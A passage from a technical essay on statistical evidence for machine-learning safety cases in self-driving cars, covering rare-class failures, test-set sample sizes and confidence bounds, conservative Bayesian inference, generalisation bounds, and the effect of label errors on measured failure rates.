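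Weighting has limits. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) shows in an example that the variance of the weights grows exponentially as the data cover a narrower part of the target population. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) warns that the variance of the estimate can become infinite. Weighting also cannot make up for a condition with no test frames. The team needs the true frequencies too, because the weighted miss rate depends on them. If heavy rain turns out to account for 10% of driving, the miss rate is 2.9%.

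### Rare dangers inside a common class

All these methods work only if someone has labelled the rare cases. A dataset with a million pedestrians may include hardly any who are lying in the road.

*Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) tested person detectors for farm vehicles in two orchards, using both typical and unusual poses. The unusual poses included falling, lying on the ground and standing on ladders, with mannequins replacing people in the dangerous ones. One leading detector of the time scored 59.5 on typical poses, 19.1 on unusual ones and 54.6 overall. These detectors are old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current ones perform, but the overall score hid the poor performance on unusual poses, much as the average did with collapsed lungs.

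The study also suggests that the mix of poses mattered more than the number of people. Its own detector scored 13.0 on unusual poses when trained only on the orange grove, where about one in 17 examples showed such a pose. When trained only on the apple orchard, where about one in six did, it scored 37.6, even though the apple training set was smaller. The orchards differed in other ways, such as foliage, so the mix may not explain the whole difference.

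Pedestrians can be a merged class, like the wildlife signs in the DR4 example. Peri and colleagues point out that the standard benchmark for nuScenes, a large driving dataset, counts adults, children, construction workers and police officers together, so adults dominate the score. When they retrained a detector to separate the classes, its average precision on children was 0.1 out of 100. Part of the low score comes from labelling children as adults, which is much less dangerous than missing them.

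The rarity of a class is a poor guide to how hard it is to detect. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) compared eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians. People with straight elbows were three times as common as people with a bent elbow, but the detectors' average miss rate was 4.9 percentage points higher for them. Side views and back views were about equally common, but the miss rate was 6.3 points higher for side views, which include most people crossing in front of the car. These frequencies come from the test images, and the detectors were trained on other data, so the result does not rule out an effect of training frequency. It does show that equalising the counts would not remove the need to measure miss rates by posture.

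Some dangers depend on a sequence of events. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes how a Cruise robotaxi tracked a pedestrian until another vehicle struck her, then behaved as if she were no longer there. The robotaxi later moved while she was trapped underneath it. Counting pedestrian images would not have revealed this problem, and adding more might not have fixed it, because the failure involved tracking and prediction.

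### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) uses two imaginary worlds to show why developers could fail to make a car safe by continuing to drive it and fixing each dangerous surprise they record. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and the developers test for a billion miles.

In the first world, 100 kinds of surprise each occur once per 100 million miles. The developers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the second world, 100,000 kinds each occur once per 100 billion miles. The developers see about 1% of them, and fixing those improves the rate only from one surprise per 1 million miles to one per 1.01 million.

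More generally, if kind $k$ occurs $r_k$ times per mile and the developers permanently fix everything they see in $m$ miles, the expected remaining rate is

$$\sum_k r_k\, e^{-r_k m}.$$

In the first world each term shrinks by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. In the second it shrinks by 1%.

Both test programmes would record about 1,000 surprises, so developers cannot tell which world they are in from the total, but they can tell from how often the same kinds of surprise recur. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, the share of future surprises that will be of an unseen kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of surprises seen. This share is close to zero in the first world and about 99% in the second. Developers could report it in a safety case, along with their rule for deciding when two surprises are of the same kind, because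 broad categories would make the tail look shorter.

Koopman's numbers are hypothetical, and he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. The argument also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Progress would be faster if training on people in yellow raincoats also helped with people in orange ones. But a fix may also fail. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

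Surprises can also occur together. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives the example of Halloween, when a whole fleet meets strangely dressed pedestrians on the same evening. Developers may then have no time to fix the first failure before the next one happens.

### Collecting for severity

In Koopman's two worlds, every unsafe surprise counts equally, but some surprises cause more harm than others. If surprises of kind $k$ occur at a rate of $r_k$ per mile and each causes expected harm $s_k$, the total risk per mile is $\sum_k r_k s_k$, and a team can collect data for the largest terms instead of waiting for them to occur. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 kinds account for 90% of the harm. Fixing the surprises that occur in a billion miles removes about 1% of the risk. If analysts could identify half of the 1,000 in advance, staging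 and fixing them would remove 45%.

Targeted collection works in some cases. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, started with a detector trained on a tenth of Waymo's public data. They used its internal features to estimate how unusual each object in the rest of the data was, filtered out objects that were merely distant or hard to see, and had people label the most unusual 3%. Nearly a third of the chosen objects were vehicles over seven metres long, compared with 2.6% in a random selection. Average precision on these vehicles was 0.57, compared with 0.44 for a detector that relied on automatic labels for the rest of the data. Choosing objects that the detector got wrong helped much less, because many were too distant or hidden for more data to make a difference.

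However, the method measures rarity, not harm. Its rarest finds included truck loading ramps, labelling mistakes and a motorcycle underneath a trailer. It is also limited to scenes that a car has already recorded.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, propose training on safety-critical events, including near misses, so that the model learns from successful escapes as well as crashes. They acknowledge that defining and finding those events is difficult. A team can create them in simulation. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, deliberately sample dangerous traffic and use importance weights to estimate how often accidents would occur in normal traffic.

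In an example from *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a normally distributed quantity exceeds five standard deviations with a probability of about 0.00000029, so ordinary sampling needs millions of draws to find a few such values. Sampling only above five standard deviations and weighting the results avoids nearly all of that work. In this example the formula gives the exact location of the tail, but in traffic the simulator's designers have to supply the dangerous possibilities. Liu and Feng also note that most existing methods of this kind handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

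Severity-weighted collection is therefore a good answer for dangers that people can name, such as a child running out or a person lying in the road. Koopman's argument still applies to the rest. He expects robotaxis to depend on remote human assistants in those cases, which works only if the car detects that it needs help. A team that relies on this needs to test the car on scenes chosen to differ from its training data and record how often it requests help in time.

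## Sample size: what failure rate a test set can support

A team counts failures, such as missed signs or late requests for help, on a finite test set, and the failure rate there may by luck be lower than on the road. A safety case therefore needs an upper limit on the failure rate as well as an estimate of it.

### From no misses to an upper limit

Suppose a detector misses each sign with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that it finds the sign in all of $n$ images is $(1-p)^n$. To get an upper limit, the team finds the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to a small number $\alpha$:

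$$p = 1 - \alpha^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln \alpha}{n}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3, so the limit is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a detector finds the sign in all of 1,000 test images, the result supports a miss rate of at most 0.3%. The formula from Salay and colleagues doesn't work in this case, because its margin is zero when there are no errors, which makes the limit zero even for ten images.

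If the detector misses $k$ signs, the limit is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = \alpha,$$

where the left side is the chance of $k$ misses or fewer. One miss in 1,000 images raises the limit from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

"95% confidence" means that a detector with a miss rate above the limit would do this well at most 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% probability that the miss rate is below the limit.

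### A target of 0.002

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) use the example of a stop-sign recogniser for public streets in Germany. The dangerous failure is a confident report that there is no stop sign when there is one. They require the probability of this failure to be at most 0.002, at 99.99% confidence, which is far stricter than the 5% miss rate that SR1 permits. Only images with a stop sign count, since no other image can produce this failure.

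A recogniser with a miss rate of exactly 0.002 would miss about 200 signs in 100,000 images. To support the target, Kläs and colleagues calculate, the test must show fewer than 149. Smaller test sets can support the same target if they contain fewer misses:

| Images with a stop sign | Most misses allowed | Chance that a recogniser with a true miss rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4,601 | 0 | 1% |
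| 10,000 | 5 | 7% |
| 100,000 | 148 | over 99.9% |

All three tests are about equally likely to reject an unsafe recogniser. The small ones also reject nearly every recogniser that is twice as good as it needs to be, so the main benefit of a large test set is that good models are more likely to pass.

These limits assume that the recogniser never leaves its operating domain. But a driver may cross into France, or the authorities may redesign the sign. Nobody can test representatively for everything outside the domain, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, that every such input leads to a failure. If a share $q$ of inputs comes from outside, then

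$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le p(1-q) + q.$$

With $q = 0.0005$, the test must support a miss rate of about 0.0015 instead of 0.002, which cuts the permitted misses to roughly 105. If $q$ reached 0.002, even a perfect test result would not be enough. Kläs and colleagues let $q$ grow over time and estimate it from fleet data and expert judgement, so the final claim depends partly on a number that cannot be checked using the test set.

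A monitor that detects likely misses while the car is driving helps in the other direction, because the car can slow down or hand over control. If the monitor catches a share $d$ of the misses, the bound becomes

$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le p(1-q-d) + q.$$

In the example, a monitor catches 85 of 200 misses, which supports a value of about 0.30 for $d$ at 99.99% confidence and raises the permitted miss rate to 0.0021. Half of the out-of-domain cases are trips outside Germany, and a GPS check that catches 99% of those raises the permitted rate to 0.0025. Kläs and colleagues leave more advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs out of the calculation, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs to test them on. They also add a term for wrong labels, which lowers the permitted rate.

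If the example's numbers came from a single test, the recogniser would fail even the most relaxed requirement, because 200 misses in 100,000 images support an upper limit of about 0.0026 at 99.99% confidence. This reflects a practical difficulty, because evidence about a monitor comes from the model's failures and a good model produces few. A team could collect more misses from deliberately hard images, but the monitor may catch those at a different rate.

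### When 100,000 frames are not 100,000 tests

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the last 80 metres before a sign in just under six seconds. At 30 frames per second, that is about 173 frames, so 100,000 frames could come from only 578 approaches. If the detector either finds a sign throughout an approach or misses it throughout, the team has 578 independent tests. Even with no misses, the team could claim with 99.99% confidence only that the miss rate is below 1.6%, which is eight times the target.

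Real errors are usually only partly correlated. If each approach supplies $m$ frames and the errors within an approach have correlation $\rho$, a standard formula for clustered samples gives an effective sample size of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of just 0.1 between frames of the same sign, the 100,000 frames provide about as much information as 5,500 independent ones. Adding new signs therefore helps much more than adding frames of the same signs.

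*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. It counts each decision, rather than each camera frame, as a trial, and warns that successive decisions may still depend on one another. It calculates the lowest confidence an assessor could justify if they had some doubt that the trials were independent. As trials without failure accumulate, this confidence first rises but later falls towards zero. A very long run without failure can mean that the monitor is reliable, or that easy conditions persisted. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) had already treated the probability of failure immediately after another failure as a separate unknown.

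The sample must also be representative. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicle hazards that arise without any component breaking, has a stopping rule for test drives. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the required distance without a hazardous event is $-\ln \alpha$ divided by the target rate, which at 95% confidence ($\alpha = 0.05$) is the rule of three again. The team must also argue that its route sufficiently covers the relevant hazardous scenarios, known and unknown.

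Covering every listed scenario does not replace the need for a representative sample. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that the failure rate remains unknown even at 100% coverage. They also cite a real case that resembles Koopman's second world. In a study of large IBM systems, over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation.

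### Reusing a test set

The calculation also assumes that the test images had no influence on the model, which is why AMLAS keeps verification data from the developers.

Testing several models on the same images costs little if the developers fix all the models beforehand. To measure the error rates of $T$ models to within $\varepsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$ that all the results are that close, a sufficient number of images is

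$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this gives 18,444 images for one model and 33,423 for twenty. But developers normally look at one model's result before they build the next. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) explains that the formula's guarantee then no longer holds, because each model depends on how the earlier ones scored. Collecting a fresh test set for every model restores the guarantee but takes about 668,000 images for twenty models.

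In the worst case, reusing a test set can make its error estimates much less accurate. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) gives a bound on the error that grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$ after $k$ models are tested on $n$ examples, compared with $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$ for models fixed beforehand. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, devised a procedure that allows many more checks on one dataset. Such procedures add noise to the results, so developers learn less about the particular examples.

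In practice, reuse has done much less harm. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that researchers who collected new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled photographs, found little or no overfitting from reuse. Scores fell on the new images, but models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. This included the newest models, whose developers had had the most time to adapt to the old images.

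This is less reassuring for a safety case than for a benchmark. An effect of half a percentage point would hardly matter when ranking image classifiers, but it is more than twice the total failure rate that Kläs and colleagues allow.

Verifiers can limit the damage from reusing a test set by reporting only "pass" or "fail" and stopping at the first pass. Until then, the developers learn only that each version failed, so the chance that an unsafe version passes is at most the sum of the chances for each test. If each test has 99.99% confidence and the developers submit twenty versions, that chance is at most 0.2%. This limit no longer holds if the verifiers also return the images that the model got wrong.

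The result covers only the version that passed, as with retraining at a hospital. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield et al., 2021) includes the same condition. Even a repair can make a model worse, and there is no general limit on how much worse.

### Failure rates too small to test

A target of 0.002 is modest by safety engineering standards. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with a probability of $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of $10^{10}$ hours. Testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

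They also ask whether developers could extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as they remove its bugs. For one program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failure should give it the following probability of running for another $t$ hours:

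$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is only 50%. An even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini do not regard a target of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour as absurd, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

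For cars, the equivalent evidence is miles driven. In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that a self-driving car is no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years. The 275 million figure comes from a RAND Corporation study, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses as its point of comparison. The RAND study also estimates that showing the car is 20% better than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles.

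Testing a stop-sign detector to a failure rate of 0.002 is feasible because labelled images are much cheaper than test miles and the target is far less strict. But the result covers only the detector. Other parts of the car have to keep most misses from becoming crashes, and the safety case needs separate evidence that they do.

### Adding what the assessor already knows

The calculations so far do not use anything the assessor knew before the test. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When the test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on which prior the assessor chooses.

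Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor only for beliefs that the evidence can justify, and then uses the least favourable prior that fits them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, developed the approach from the case of an expert making a claim about a system's probability of failure. In the version for cars by Zhao, Salako and colleagues, the assessor is confident to degree $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal $\epsilon$, and wants to know whether it is below a less strict limit $p$. After $n$ miles without a failure, the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs is

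$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

The worst case is a good car that only just meets the goal and a bad car that only just exceeds the limit, because their records are the hardest to tell apart.

Suppose the developers aimed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded. To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the assessor starts from odds of 9 to 1 and needs odds of 19 to 1. The required distance is

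$$n \approx \frac{\ln(19/9)}{p - \epsilon} = \frac{0.747}{1.08 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 69 \text{ million miles},$$

instead of 275 million. If the assessor's initial confidence is only 10%, the distance is 476 million miles.

Most of the saving comes from the assessor's initial belief. An assessor who started at 95% would need no miles of driving. The initial belief of 90% therefore needs strong evidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that some of it could come from simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. The same belief would be much harder to justify for a learned component on its own.

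The saving also depends on how much confidence the claim requires. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the stop-sign recogniser misses at most 0.0005 of signs, and wants 99.99% confidence that it misses at most 0.002. The formula then requires about 4,670 images without a miss, slightly more than the 4,601 needed without any prior belief. The two kinds of confidence mean different things, but a 90% prior does little to shorten this test.

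Prior evidence can carry over to a new version of the software, but the new version still needs testing of its own. If version A has driven 69 million miles without a death and the assessor is 99% confident that version B is no worse, B needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million.

Failures greatly increase the mileage this method requires. After 43 deaths, roughly the number to expect in the RAND study's 5 billion miles, the assessor with 90% initial confidence would need about 79 billion miles. Salako and Muhammad show that a single failure can permanently reduce the worst-case confidence to zero. This happens when the assessor knows which type of failure occurred, such as a missed hazard, and has not ruled out that a good monitor would almost never fail that way. If the log records only that something failed, confidence can recover under the same calculation,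 so recording less detail can make the software look safer.

### Bounds from learning theory

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to neural networks and mentions generalisation bounds as one possible source of prior confidence. A generalisation bound is a theoretical limit on a model's error on new inputs, and classical bounds need only the training data.

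The formula for testing $T$ models on one dataset shows the idea. Training picks one network out of all those it could have produced, so $T$ becomes the number of possible networks. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. With a million training examples,

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2n}} \approx 3.3.$$

The bound therefore guarantees only that the true error rate is at most 330 percentage points above the training error rate. Error rates cannot exceed 100%, so this bound gives no information, and researchers call it vacuous.

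PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the count of networks with a measure of how much training changed the model. With probability $1-\delta$,

$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $R$ is the true error rate and $\hat{R}$ the training error rate, both averaged over random variations of the network. KL measures the distance between the distribution of networks after training and one the developers chose before seeing the data. This distance tends to be very large for big networks. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports that standard bounds on the weights are often vacuous for language models too.

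Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, finds that classical error bounds exceed 940% for networks that read handwritten digits, and proposes a bound that stays between 8.8% and 9.4% whatever the network's size. However, the theorem allows any division of the data space into cells, and with a single cell the complexity term is zero. The theorem would then give a low error bound to a network that had memorised random labels, so a safety case should not rely on it.

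Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, obtain much tighter bounds by avoiding the parameters. They train a network without one fifth of the data and use its internal features to classify each held-out image by its nearest neighbours. To bound the error rate of a network trained on all the data, they add up limits on three rates: how often the neighbours give the wrong label, how often the neighbours' label differs from the first network's, and how often the two networks disagree. The best bound for a network trained from scratch is 12.4% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. With features from a network trained on other data, the bound for the nearest-neighbour classifier is 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 23.1% on ImageNet, close to its measured error rates of 0.9% and 20.9%.

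These bounds are impressive, but they rely on labelled images the developers held out, so they are closer to test results than to predictions from training data. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) likewise finds that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are significantly weaker than estimates from a test set.

The bounds also apply only to the kind of data they were calculated from, a limitation Dietterich described for learning theory in general, so a bound calculated from summer images does not cover snow. Göring and colleagues also report bounds for ImageNet-V2, a newer and harder test set, but they calculated those from labelled ImageNet-V2 images.

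For the stop-sign recogniser, a bound of 12.4% would be about sixty times the target failure rate of 0.002. A team with 50,000 independent labelled images of stop signs would do better to keep 5,000 of them for verification. If the recogniser found the sign in all 5,000, that result would directly support the target.

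## Accuracy: label errors and the claims they undermine

Finding the sign in all of 5,000 test images supports a claim that a recogniser's failure rate is below 0.002 only if the labels on those images are right. AMLAS deals with labels under accuracy. Ashmore and colleagues also include sensor errors, faults in the software that collects and processes the data, and configuration management, which should prevent mistakes such as pairing new images with an old label file. Labels matter most for a test result because verifiers count failures by comparing the model's answers with the labels.

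Kläs and colleagues define a labelling fault as a label that differs from the one that the model's intended purpose calls for. Other problems can look the same in the data:

- In an ambiguous case, the input does not settle the answer. A red smudge 80 metres away may be a stop sign or an advertisement.
- Experts can disagree with each other, and even with themselves. In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, a radiologist judged the labels of two chest X-ray collections twice, and reached the same verdict on 92% of one sample and 56% of the other.
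- A loose annotation rule leaves labellers to decide what counts. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had to settle whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face.

A team can correct a wrong label, and if a labelling rule is too loose, it can tighten the rule and relabel. An ambiguous image has no correct label, and deleting it would make the test easier than real driving. It is better to record how many labellers gave each answer, or to keep "uncertain" as a separate verdict, as *HLE-Verified* (2026) does in its audit of a difficult exam for language models.

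The annotation rule also determines how many errors an audit finds. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, searched 1,497 images from KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, for pedestrians missing from the original labels, which contained 896. They found between 42 and 683 more, depending on how small a person could be and still count, how sure the annotators had to be, and whether the search included regions that KITTI's makers had marked as "don't care". A label error rate in a safety case is therefore hard to interpret unless the case also states the annotation rule.

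### Noise in training, false evidence in testing

Models tolerate a fair amount of random error in training labels. If labellers mislabel 10% of stop signs at random, 90% of the images of any given kind of stop sign still have the right label, so a model minimises its average loss by recognising them. *CanID*, a study of a classifier for childhood cancers, scrambled between 5% and 50% of the training labels. Accuracy declined as the share rose, but remained comparable to the original accuracy.

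Systematic label errors don't average out. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues examined labels for an enlarged heart in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026). The labels came from MIMIC-CXR, a public X-ray collection labeled by programs that read radiologists' reports. They identified 14 of the 1,080 enlarged hearts that radiologists confirmed. In 95% of the other cases, the report didn't mention the heart, perhaps because the patient had a more urgent problem. The programs had read the reports correctly, but a model trained on these labels would learn what doctors write down instead of what the image shows. Enlarged hearts made up half of the audited set, so the audit doesn't give an error rate for the whole collection.

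Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, directly measured how label errors affect training. They found that at least 27% of the test labels in MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark in which language models calculate medical risk scores from patient notes, were probably wrong or impossible to compute. They then trained one model on the original training labels and another on recalculated ones. The second model scored 13.5 percentage points higher on cases that physicians had labelled.

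Even a low rate of label errors in test data can badly distort a result. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, studied an algorithm for diabetic eye disease on 736,083 images from a Chinese screening programme. The algorithm appeared to detect 79.6% of the images that needed referral. Ophthalmologists then re-examined a sample of the images on which the algorithm and the labels disagreed, and judged that 64% of the supposed misses needed no referral. Correcting for this raised the measured detection rate to 92.1%, although the estimated label error rate was only 1.2%. The effect was large because the errors were concentrated among the few images labelled as needing referral, about 13% of which were labelled wrongly.

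### What audits have found

In the best-known audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for errors in ten popular datasets. They used confident learning, which relies on a model's predictions for examples it hasn't trained on. The method estimates how often each true class receives each label, and uses this to estimate the number of errors. It then flags that many examples, starting with those where the model's predictions most strongly favour another label. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a random sample of the flagged examples. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers accepted it.

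The workers confirmed about half of the flagged examples on average. Estimated error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches, and averaged 3.3%. The rate for ImageNet's validation set was 5.8%, or 2,916 images. A majority of workers agreed on a single replacement label for only 1,428 of those. For the rest, both labels applied, neither did, or the workers couldn't agree.

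Experts then checked images that the method had not flagged and found problems in 16% of them, which brought the estimate for ImageNet to about 20%. Roughly half of that 20% are images for which the given label and another are both valid. Volkov and colleagues later relabelled the whole validation set and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong. A third of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% contained nothing from ImageNet's thousand classes.

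In a study by Northcutt and colleagues, correcting the test labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models. But on the 1,428 images with an agreed replacement label, the model that did best on the original labels fell to 29th after correction, and ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last to first. Larger models seem to have learned patterns in the labellers' mistakes along with the task. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if these mislabelled images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

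This comparison may favour ResNets, because a ResNet-50 picked out the suspect images and the replacement label was the one it rated more likely. The relabelling by Volkov and colleagues offers some independent support. EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, beats the language model GPT-5.4 by about 14 points overall. But where an image has a single valid label that contradicts the original, EVA-02 is right 36% of the time and GPT-5.4 46%. However, the annotators had received suggestions from language models, which could favour GPT-5.4.

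In driving data, the main problem is missing labels. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four datasets and ended up with 60% more objects in KITTI and 5% more in Cityscapes, another street-scene dataset. Many of the added objects were tiny or lay in KITTI's "don't care" regions. Missing objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and on which annotators largely agreed amounted to 2.4% of KITTI's original total.

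With the new labels, the score of one detector trained on KITTI fell from 78.5 to 27.3, while that of Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Grounding DINO moved from fourth of six to first on KITTI, although the paper describes rankings as largely stable. Much of this change is probably due to the different labelling rule, since the other detectors had learned what KITTI's makers chose not to label.

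DR3, the AMLAS example that requires each bounding box to contain the whole stop sign, does not cover missing labels. A sign that nobody labelled has no box, so it cannot violate the requirement. Checking a random sample of boxes, as the example does, will never find such a sign, so the team has to sample whole images.

Recent audits of language model benchmarks report some much higher error rates. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate of 6.5% for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and removed 5.3% of the questions from a group of Arabic benchmarks. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) found error rates of 52.8% and 62.8% in two benchmarks for turning questions into database queries. *SALUS* (2026) audited a random sample of 200 tasks from the first benchmark's larger development set and found errors in 68, of which 47 still had errors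 after a review by the benchmark's makers.

Some of these faults are in the question or the grading. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a task whose instructions omitted a requirement that the grading program enforced. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 failures on three physics benchmarks and attributed only four to the model.

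Such results are more likely as models improve. Suppose faulty labels make 2% of a model's correct answers look wrong. If the model actually fails 20% of the time, label errors account for about 7% of its apparent failures. If it fails 1% of the time, they account for about two thirds. Safety-critical components should be closer to the second case.

### Adding label errors to the failure rate

According to *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022), UL 4600 requires an acceptably low incidence of mislabelled data. Kläs and colleagues provide a way to work out what is acceptable for a given target. A real failure either counts as a failure in the test or does not, and it can escape the count only if the label is wrong. Therefore

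$$p_{\text{true}} \le p_{\text{measured}} + p_{\text{label}},$$

where $p_{\text{label}}$ is the label error rate. For their stop-sign recogniser, with its target of 0.002 at 99.99% confidence, the bound gives these limits:

| Label error rate | Failure rate the test must support | Misses allowed in 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | fewer than 149 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0015 | about 105 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | fewer than 64 |
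| 0.0015 | 0.0005 | about 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 | no result is good enough |

One wrong label in a thousand thus cuts the number of permitted misses by more than half. A recogniser that misses 0.1% of the signs in the test data would nearly always pass with perfect labels, but only about once in 10,000 attempts under the stricter limit. At a label error rate of 0.002, the bound supports no claim, however many images the team tests. Of the ten datasets that Northcutt and colleagues examined, only MNIST has an estimated label error rate below 0.002.

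The label error rate is an estimate. Showing with 99.99% confidence that it is at most 0.001 would require rechecking about 9,200 labels and finding no errors. Most audits are far smaller. *VeRA* (2026) reports an expert check of 220 generated mathematics problems that found no errors. At 95% confidence, this supports an error rate of at most 1.4% if the generated variants are independent, or 2.0% if problems from the same template tend to share errors.

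The test set in the stop-sign example contains only images that labellers marked as having a stop sign. An image included by mistake has no sign to miss, so it cannot hide a missed sign. The dangerous errors are signs that labellers overlooked, which never entered the test set. The bound still holds if $p_{\text{label}}$ is the share of real signs that labellers overlooked, but rechecking the 100,000 images won't reveal that share.

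The team would have to search the frames in which labellers marked no stop sign. If one frame in 1,000 contains a sign and labellers overlook 0.1% of signs, about one in a million of those frames contains an overlooked sign. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, the team would have to check about three million of them and find no overlooked signs. Comparing the labels with a map of known stop signs would take far less work.

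### When the model and the labeller make the same mistake

The bound assumes the worst case, in which the model fails on every wrongly labelled input and the wrong label hides the failure. Kläs and colleagues justify this by observing that inputs that are hard to label are often hard for the model too. For example, the labeller and the model can both miss a sign behind branches.

The eye-screening study suggests how pessimistic the assumption is. Wang and colleagues corrected only labels that the algorithm disagreed with, but they also checked a small sample of agreements. Of 1,000 images that both the graders and the algorithm had passed as needing no referral, one did need it. At that rate, both would have missed about 630 images across the whole dataset. The algorithm caught about 3,000 others that the graders missed, so it would have missed roughly 17% of the images the graders missed.

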